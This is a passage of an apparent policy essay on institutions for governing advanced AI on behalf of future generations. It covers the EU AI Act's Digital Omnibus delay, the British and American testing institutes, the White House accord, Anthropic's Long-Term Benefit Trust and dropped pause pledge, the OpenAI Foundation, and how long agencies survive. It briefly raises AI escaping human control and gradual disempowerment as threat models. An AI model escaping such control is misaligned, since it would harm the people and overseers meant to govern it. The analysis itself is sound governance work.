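According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the official aims of the amendments were to simplify the Act, reduce the burden on companies and address difficulties in applying it. One real difficulty was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. A regulator soon loses respect if it punishes firms for missing standards that haven't been written. But the timing of the amendments was bad. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls it "the very last minute", and firms that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for work their slower competitors could put off.

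The change also shows that a law is much easier to delay than to write. Legislators took more than three years to agree on the Act, while the Omnibus was in force eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The adoption of a law is therefore weak evidence that an institution is secure, particularly if the law's most expensive duties start years later, when different politicians hold office and the companies affected have had time to organise.

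The EU has postponed some of its AI rules but has not abandoned the project. National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus added new prohibitions and gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, a larger role in enforcement. The postponed duties mainly concern decisions about jobs, schools, credit and public services. A sixteen-month delay could leave some families with unjust decisions that also damage their children's prospects, but governments can compensate people for many of these harms.

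The Omnibus did not postpone the separate rules that bear most directly on the gravest harms. These rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to include large-scale damage to public safety or to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

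No other body considered here has comparable power. But the Act applies to models that companies offer or use in Europe, and it exempts military and national security uses. A company could lose control of a system during training outside Europe before any European official had a reason to look at it. A recall would also come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights.

The Act's stated purposes are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation, and they don't mention a duty to people not yet born. But the Act refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose preamble says that enjoying those rights entails duties to future generations. That is a weak basis for a lawsuit, though an official who wanted to consider long-term harm could reasonably cite it.

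In March 2026 the European Commission also adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, under Commissioner Glenn Micallef. It promised to use foresight more, create an index of fairness between generations and report on progress in early 2028. Tilbury contrasts the strategy with the stalled UN envoy. But one of the strategy's main tools, a "Youth Check" on major proposals, covers effects on people already alive. The Commission could connect the strategy to its AI policy by assessing how any proposal to delay or weaken an AI rule would affect later generations.

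### Two testing institutes with new names

Britain and the United States took a faster route. In November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the British government founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and study their risks. The same week, the American government announced an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Both were set up without a new law, so they could start within months but had no legal right to enter a company or inspect a model.

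Both also changed their names under new governments. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks were to serve as industry's main government contact for testing, evaluate national security risks, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

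The change of emphasis has mixed implications for later generations. A focus on biological weapons fits the danger of extinction fairly well, and the British institute also studies loss of control. But neither institute is well placed to notice a society slowly losing the skills to govern itself, or unfair decisions accumulating from one generation to the next. The American institute also has a duty to help the industry it tests, and an official who reported an alarming result would have to consider both duties.

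The American institute is also the best evidence that a body can survive without its own statute. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day back in office, and it kept working. Tanner and colleagues report that it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. More leading developers now cooperate with it than before the change of president.

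A government can also sideline a body without closing it, by giving its important work to others. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. The order rules out any licence requirement. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the scheme would use CAISI's tests or run alongside them.

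Outsiders can't easily check, because the government has kept the details confidential. In September 2026, a coalition asked Trump to release them in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The government has good reasons to keep a test for biological weapons secret, but less reason to hide who does the testing or what happens when a model fails. With the details confidential, a later government could also stop the whole process without anyone outside noticing.

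### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is just the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord, promising internal controls and monitoring, external audits and board oversight.

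The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published schedule for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Basic in-house standards for those controls and, if possible, a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

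The wording is quite loose. A company keeps its promise by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline. The last commitment is only to aim for a meeting. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so an audit could confirm that a firm met them all while its models remained dangerous. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

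The accord's great advantage is speed. If Paul Christiano is right that AI could escape human control within three years, a promise that takes effect in three months may do more good than a law that takes six and a half years. An existing monitoring team could also do the work required by a later law, and an auditor's first report would give legislators evidence they now lack.

But the accord covers only six companies. In the experiments on shared resources, letting two of five players ignore the vote was enough to ruin most of the pools, and every company may ignore this accord. Missing a deadline would cause a signatory some embarrassment, but not a rival that never signed.

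The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the accord remains voluntary, a future president could drop it without asking Congress.

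### Britain's missing regulator

Britain has a respected AI testing institute but no AI regulator. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, called for one in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". It wants a dedicated AI Bill that bans the most dangerous uses, places responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm, and sets up a regulator that can impose strong penalties.

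The committee focused mostly on current problems, including sexual deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and facial recognition in public places. A regulator designed only around the committee's evidence might have good lawyers but nobody who could examine a frontier model. The AI Security Institute employs people who can test a model, but it can't order a company to act on the results.

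Parliament could solve both problems by giving the new regulator legal powers over the most capable models, a close link to the institute's scientists and a duty to consider irreversible harm to people not yet born. This would add only a few clauses to a bill the committee already wants.

Britain could also use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common commitments on human oversight of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

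The United States and China both belong to the G20, so an agreement there could cover nearly all the leading developers, which British law alone could not. An agreement among governments to disclose incidents would also help people who are waiting for better evidence. But the G20 has no permanent staff and can't enforce what its members sign. Its presidency passes to another country after a year, so anything agreed at the summit that ends a presidency would immediately depend on the next host's enthusiasm.

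If Britain waited for such an agreement before passing a law, the institute would remain without legal powers in the meantime, and politicians might lose interest. The government has recently given AI more prominence. In July 2026 it appointed a minister for AI who attends Cabinet, and it has also reorganised the department that used to house the institute. A prime minister with other priorities could reverse both decisions without a vote in Parliament.

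### A base to extend, or too dependent on politics?

Many people who work with these bodies see them as a base to build on. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a sequence of steps for developing the Dialogue within the UN. Supporters of this approach can point out that the hardest early work is already done. The British and American institutes have trained staff and regular contact with companies, the UN has a panel with members from every region, and the EU has written legal definitions that other countries can copy. Starting again would take years, and there may not be enough time.

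Sceptics can point to what happened to these bodies in 2025 and 2026. States praised future generations and then declined to fund a single envoy. The American government opposed the UN's panel, changed the purpose of its own institute and then gave other agencies the lead on access to models. The EU postponed duties a few days before they applied. In each case, the people who weakened or delayed the institution acted within their powers, often for a respectable reason such as saving money or reducing paperwork. Nobody involved in these decisions could penalise delay on behalf of future people.

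All public bodies depend on political will to some extent, but they differ in how many people must agree to weaken them. An American president can abandon the accord alone. A British minister can redirect the institute, though colleagues may object. The UN panel could lose its funding if a few donors left, and it would end if the General Assembly chose not to continue it. Changing the AI Act requires agreement from the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Act is therefore the most secure by this measure, but the Omnibus shows that even these three institutions can agree within a year when companies and governments want the same thing.

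The same flexibility can help later generations. A government that can redirect an institute in a week can strengthen it just as quickly after a frightening incident, if the institute still has its scientists. This is a reason to keep weak bodies running. Flexibility doesn't help with a harm that arrives without warning, because a body that can only request access to a model has no power to stop the harm as it happens.

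The evidence suggests that today's public AI bodies can gather information, but most cannot stop a dangerous system. The testing institutes and the UN panel already produce knowledge that a stronger regulator would need. Only the EU can order a company to withdraw a model, and only from its own market. Extending that power elsewhere would require new laws in the countries where the developers are based, above all the United States and China, and the UN's current plans would not require them to pass any.

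Some improvements need no new powers. The UN panel may publish thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary, and it has planned some on the environment, child safety and how well existing AI rules work. It could, without any government's permission, add one on irreversible harm to people not yet born, covering lock-in as well as extinction. If it published that brief before the review of the Compact, states could consult it when deciding whether to keep the panel, and again when they review the Declaration in 2028.

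## Can an AI company bind itself to the interests of later generations?

Most governments have little power to stop a dangerous AI system, but its developer can refuse to train it, delay its release or withdraw it from customers. If a company could bind itself to use that control for the benefit of later generations, the protection would apply wherever the company operated and could start before any legislation passed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, included an early version of this arrangement in its investment documents in 2021 and had a working trust by 2023, before the EU finished writing its AI Act.

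Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the company's motive in terms of externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who had no part in it. Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be unusually large and thinks laws and social norms have not caught up with them. The general public can't bargain with an AI company as its customers and suppliers can, and people not yet born can't bargain at all.

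### Permission to consider the future

Directors of an ordinary American company have strong reasons to put stockholders first, because stockholders elect them, can remove them and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also consider other people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

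The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the sale's effect on public debate. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also quotes experts who think public benefit status leaves a company wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit and how to measure it. Directors may protect later generations, but the stockholders who elect them have little reason to complain if they don't.

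Anthropic therefore added a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can take them to court if they manage it badly. Trustees of a purpose trust pursue a stated aim instead. This suits future generations, because the founders don't have to identify anyone who will benefit, but it also means that there is no beneficiary who can sue the trustees.

### How Anthropic's trust works

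The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, hold no shares in the company, and must consult its directors and chief executive before making an appointment, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Morley and his co-authors were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral.

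The trust had four trustees in late October 2026. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. None has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who has, was one of the first trustees but has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It helps that trustees can ask the company for information and resources, but the company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

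The fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced him, but a trustee who may want to work for the company has a reason not to annoy it. Hungary barred recent politicians from becoming its commissioner for future generations, and Anthropic could set a similar waiting period for trustees who want to join its staff.

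The trustees' power comes from a single special share. Anthropic completed its stock market listing in November 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, with five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | A financial stake and one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | A financial stake, but almost no votes |
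| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | Election and removal of most directors |

The "general vote" covers almost everything stockholders decide, including who fills the board seats that the trust does not elect. So the trustees and the founders together choose the whole board, and Anthropic warns public investors that they will generally have no effect on any result "regardless of how they vote". *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the split among Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the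 trustees' influence should grow as the founders leave.

The trustees are entitled to elect four of seven directors but have seldom had all four in place. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026), reconstructs the board's membership as of 7 October. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three by stockholders, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie. Another of the trust's directors had joined only in April, so on this reconstruction the trustees' majority had lasted a few weeks. It must be hard to find a good director for such a company, but while the seat was empty the trustees had given up the main power the trust was set up to hold.

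Suppose tests on a new model give worrying but inconclusive results, and a rival is about to release something similar. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't forbid the release. They could request the test results and urge the directors to wait. If the directors they had elected refused, the trustees could dismiss them and elect others, who could outvote the rest of the board by four to three. Replacing directors might work for a decision that takes months, but if the company planned to release the model within days, the trustees could stop it only if the directors already agreed with them.

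### Who can overrule the trustees, and who can sue them?

When Morley and his co-authors described the trust in 2023, most changes to it needed the trustees' consent. But a "failsafe" let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without that consent, with the required majority rising over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody had shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. The agreement was still undisclosed in October 2026, four days before the filing, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article.

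The listing shifted the balance towards the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Public investors can't do so alone in an ordinary vote, since they never hold more than 49.9 per cent. This protects the trust quite well from a fund manager who wants higher profits next quarter, but less well from the company's own leaders, who might sincerely believe the trustees were being too cautious.

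Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. If that happened, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. But like directors of any other public benefit corporation, they would be allowed to consider the future without anyone making them do so.

A court could enforce the trust agreement if someone with the right to sue asked it to. Morley and his co-authors explain that Delaware law allows the agreement to give enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both might well sue trustees who held the company back without good reason, but they would have much less motive to sue trustees who approved everything. A charity or a commissioner for future generations would be more likely to challenge trustees who were too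 lenient, but the agreement gives neither the right to sue. If Delaware law permits it, giving an outsider that right would do more for later generations than adding another distinguished trustee.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI reached a similar structure, but it began as a nonprofit. It later needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a business that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

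The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states, made a focus on safety and security a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI therefore has an agreement that public officials can enforce. But attorneys general answer to living voters, and they can agree to change the terms.

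The Foundation's weak point is its lack of independence from the company. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who are supposed to check a decision have usually helped to make it. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the current board himself. Fried thinks the directors are no more constrained than those who ran OpenAI in 2023. He also suspects that if investors disliked the structure, OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to relax it. Christiano's arrival at least adds a director who takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously.

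### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

In their 2026 paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, compare the two AI companies with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They count only three businesses that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is their term for the risk that such guardians will hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians intended.

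When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers organised boycotts, several American states sold Unilever shares held by their pension funds, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Unilever responded in 2022 by overriding the board and giving the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

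OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors gave in, Altman returned, and the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats.

| | Ben & Jerry's board | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Protect the brand's mission against its owner | Appoint all directors and veto decisions on safety | Elect most directors |
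| Who chose the guardians | The existing members | Altman, according to Fried | The existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| Who can weaken it | Unilever, as it did in 2022 | The company, if the attorneys general agree | Founders and employees together |
| Record in a crisis | Overridden | Earlier version backed down in 2023 | None yet |

Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and both failures have other possible explanations. The Ben & Jerry's board chose one of the most divisive subjects in politics, and Unilever's shares may have fallen partly for reasons unrelated to Ben & Jerry's. At OpenAI, nobody knows what Altman would have done if the directors had not acted, so it is hard to say how much their attempt damaged safety.

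The OpenAI case shows that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff would rather leave with him. An AI company's value lies largely in people who can leave and continue the same work elsewhere. Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous project would therefore need to persuade many of the researchers first. This would probably be easiest if the trustees had explained in advance what would make them intervene.

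Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because, when he and Reiter wrote, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He expects this "kill switch" to make trustees back off when investors strongly object, which would avoid a destructive fight, though he admits that nobody has tested it. The kill switch makes sense for investors but is much less attractive for later generations. Trustees who always back off could win small delays and extra tests, but they would lose whenever safety became very expensive, which is when later generations would need them most. An unchecked body of five people who chose one another would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

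### The promise to pause

Anthropic had also made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and the company would have to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. By May 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, and a pause would have cost its investors far more.

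In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It now holds that slowing down works only if its competitors slow down too. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but further measures to control the pace of AI have to cover the whole industry. In its older account of the trust, Anthropic made the related argument that good safety research requires the most advanced models, which take commercial success to build. A company that stopped alone would lose its income and its influence over how others behave.

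This argument is reasonable, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep going. Almost any developer could use it, and if all of them did, nobody would ever pause. Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons to go faster. Mowshowitz reports that the core of its business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Whether Anthropic does more harm than good by racing depends on whether its presence among the leaders makes the others more careful, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have answered that question convincingly.

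The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped the promise. The trustees may have agreed that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good, or they may have disagreed but been unable to prevent the change. If the reconstruction of the board is right, the trust had appointed at most three of the directors then in office. It would help outsiders if the trustees had to publish their opinion each time Anthropic weakened a safety commitment.

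Ulysses stayed tied to the mast because his crew ignored his pleas for release. If a company can rewrite its own policy, no one can hold it to the policy in this way. Anthropic could have made its promise harder to break by putting it in its charter or requiring the trustees' consent to any change. But that would also have made a badly worded promise harder to fix, and the company might never have made the promise on those terms.

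### One company or the whole industry

Even a perfect trust could directly control only one developer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five companies each have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6 per cent a year. If one company stops completely, what happens next depends on its rivals:

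| How the other four respond | Risk for each of them | Combined yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 2% | 7.8% |
| They hurry to win its customers | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| They become more careful | 1.5% | 5.9% |

The pause would lose its whole benefit if the other four companies became modestly hastier, and its benefit would more than double if they became modestly more careful. Anthropic's position implies that something like the second row is likely. People who want it to pause regardless may be hoping for the third row, perhaps because a leading company that stopped work would frighten governments into acting. Nobody has good evidence about how rivals would respond, and American and Chinese competitors could respond differently.

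Rivals' reactions matter less for some harms. If Anthropic prevented the theft of a dangerous model's weights, nobody could misuse a stolen copy, whatever OpenAI did. A company can also refuse to help a government set up permanent surveillance, though the government might find another supplier. Trustees are most useful where the company itself would directly cause the harm. They can do least about gradual disempowerment, where a company that declined to replace human workers would mostly lose business to companies that replaced theirs.

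Trustees still have some influence over the industry. Anthropic's trustees could choose directors who want the company to support laws that bind it and its competitors. They could also ask the company to replace its old promise with a conditional one, to pause as soon as named rivals agreed to do the same. Anthropic would lose nothing while the others refused, and the change would show whether it meant what it said about acting together. But someone would have to check that every company had stopped. Trustees can request information only from their own company, so the inspector would have to come from a government or from a body that all the companies had agreed to admit.

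## How can an institution be made to last without fixing its mistakes in place?

An inspection body that every AI company had agreed to admit would need to last for decades, because companies will keep building new systems. Its rules would also need to change, because its founders would have written them for the AI of their own time. But a legal protection that stops a hostile minister from weakening the body can also prevent a supportive one from fixing its flaws.

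### How long public bodies survive

Many US federal agencies have ended, though political scientists used to write as if government agencies never did. Using the US government's official manual, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, or 59 per cent, had ended by the close of 1997. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so an agency's average risk of ending was about 3.8 per cent a year.

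An agency's work often continued after the agency was closed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining tasks to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Politics was one of the main causes of these closures. An agency's yearly risk of closure rose by about 67 per cent under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. If one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency at the start and the other party later controlled both, the risk more than tripled. Good performance may not protect an agency much. Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than the rest.

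International organisations can also be short-lived. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years of their founding.

Other organisations survive without doing their job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organisations for economic cooperation and classed about 52 per cent as functioning, 10 per cent as dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which still operate but make no progress towards their goals. She counted an active organisation as a zombie if its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic features would predict. The test is crude, because even a good secretariat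 can't make companies trade, but it identifies failures that a count of surviving organisations would miss.

Even a small yearly risk adds up over the decades for which an AI body might have to work. If the risk stays constant, the chance of survival is (1 − risk) multiplied by itself once for each year:

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
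| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 3.8% (the American average) | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

In practice, an agency's risk of ending changes as it ages. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, allowed for this and estimated that agencies without particular protections had about a 20 to 25 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. An institution that survives may also not function. About 58 per cent of the surviving organisations in Gray's study were functioning. If that share applied to an AI body with a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, its chance of both lasting and working would be about 21 per cent.

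An obvious remedy is to build several institutions. If three bodies each have a 2 per cent chance of ending in any year, and their fates are independent, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one survives for fifty years. That chance would be lower if the same events threatened all three, as they probably would. Of the international organisations in existence, 29 per cent ended during the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent during the 1980s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, also identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that they end.

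Suppose that half of each body's 2 per cent risk comes from events that would end all three at once. The chance that at least one survives then falls from 74 to 57 per cent. For AI bodies, the shared event might be a war, a financial crisis or a decision by the American government to keep inspectors out of American companies. Founders can reduce this risk by giving the three bodies different host countries, legal forms and sources of money, because three offices funded by the same ministry would be little safer than one.

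### Purpose, geography and capacity

Stix sorts the choices facing founders into three groups: what an institution is for, which countries belong to it, and what staff and equipment it has. She describes four possible purposes, and the European Union already has bodies that do something similar to each:

| Role | Task | Existing example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Bring members' rules and projects into line | European Data Protection Board | Tends to amplify what its members already want |
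| Analyser | Collect evidence and find gaps | European Parliament's Think Tank | Depends on whoever supplies the information |
| Developer | Write proposals for new rules | European Commission | Needs foresight, and politicians willing to act |
| Investigator | Check whether others obey the rules | European Court of Auditors | Needs legal access to records that others would rather keep private |

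Preventing irreversible harm requires at least a body that can investigate, since companies hold most of the evidence. But survival data suggest that organisations with more modest tasks last longer. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, technical and scientific organisations had about a 40 per cent lower yearly risk of ending than economic ones. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, founded in 1875, survived both world wars. An office that measured what AI systems can do would resemble it, and governments that disagreed about much else might still want its results.

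But the bureau has lasted partly because nobody loses a war or a fortune over its decisions. An institution that could order a company to stop training a model would more closely resemble the security organisations in the same data, which were more likely than average to end without a successor. This is a reason to put measurement and enforcement in separate bodies. If politicians abolished the enforcement body, the experts in the measurement body would still be at work, and a later government could build on what they knew. However, separate bodies would have to spend time keeping each other informed, and the delay could matter in an emergency.

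Organisations with wide membership also tend to last longer. European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones over the two centuries. The First World War and its aftermath ended 9 of the 12 European organisations but only 4 of the 25 global ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that broad organisations can shift their activities when one region or subject is in trouble. Success may also attract members, so wide membership may not explain the whole difference. The drawback is that broad organisations act more slowly. Stix cites the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, who compared the EU to a tanker and a single country to a speedboat. A global AI body would have more than seven times as many members to consult as the EU.

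Whether an institution can work at all depends partly on its resources and staff. Stix recommends that AI bodies have their own computing power, data and testers so that they can check what companies tell them. If a company is the only source of information about what is technically possible, it can shape the rules to suit itself. Gray adds that an institution has to be somewhere talented people want to live. Caribbean governments put the secretariat of their trade organisation, CARICOM, in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour a prime minister who helped found the organisation. Guyana was fairly prosperous then, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, with high rates of violent crime. By 2012 the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts, and young staff tended to leave once they had an impressive line on their CVs.

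An AI body would have an even harder time, because it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Paying well enough would be expensive, which could make it a target for politicians looking for savings.

### Powers, people and money

A power to block others may be safer with an ordinary regulator that has many users than with a small office representing future people, who can't support it. The early ends of the Israeli and Hungarian offices for future generations suggest that a body with such a power will provoke opposition and not last long. But Lewis estimates that an American regulatory agency has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies. Regulators can also block things that powerful people want to do, but businesses come to rely on their approval, and the public expects somebody to check medicines and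 aircraft. The drawback of a power to block is that a mistaken refusal keeps something useful from everyone.

An institution that only gives advice makes fewer enemies than one with power over others, but it can still be closed. The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 and had no power over anyone, yet Congress closed it in 1995.

The British House of Lords offers a precedent for a power of delay. In 1909 the Lords rejected the government's budget. The Parliament Act of 1911 took away their veto over most bills but let them delay many of these for about two years, which a later Act reduced to about one. They have kept that power ever since, because a government willing to wait can always overcome their opposition. Delay would suit irreversible decisions such as publishing a model's weights. It is less useful when a rival country is about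 to do the same thing.

The rules for appointing and removing leaders also matter. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so they have no need to please governments to win a second term. In Lewis's data, fixed terms raised an agency's chance of lasting fifty years from about 25 to 35 per cent, though this was the least certain of his results. Limits on how many board members could belong to one party more than doubled the chance. With other features held constant, though, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those run by a board or commission, possibly because commissions are seen as slow.

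Lewis's data end in 1997, well before President Trump began dismissing commissioners whose fixed terms had not expired, so fixed terms in the United States may now protect less than they did. When they do work, they can also make it harder for a government to carry out its policies. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because "transportation should be no political football". As president, he couldn't get the country's scattered transport agencies to follow a coherent policy, and he came to support putting them in one department. A government that wanted stricter AI rules could have similar trouble getting independent agencies to adopt them.

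Protected funding had one of the largest effects on how long agencies lasted. Agencies exempt from the normal White House budget review had about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others. An older example is the European commission that managed shipping on the lower Danube from 1856. It collected dues from ships, borrowed on private markets and kept its own treasury. It survived the First World War, although the victors expelled several of its members, and lasted until 1939.

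An AI body could charge developers a fee for each large model they train. Its income wouldn't depend on a yearly vote, but it would grow with the industry, which would give the body a reason to keep companies training. Independent funding also can't protect a body from its own leader. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the central bank rather than by Congress, and in February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next instalment.

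Lewis argues that insulated agencies last mainly because their policies stay close to what the typical member of Congress wants, and only secondarily because they are hard to abolish. This should worry anyone who cares about later generations, because an AI body could last the same way, by adopting the priorities of today's legislators, including their neglect of people not yet born.

### Constitutions, treaties and courts

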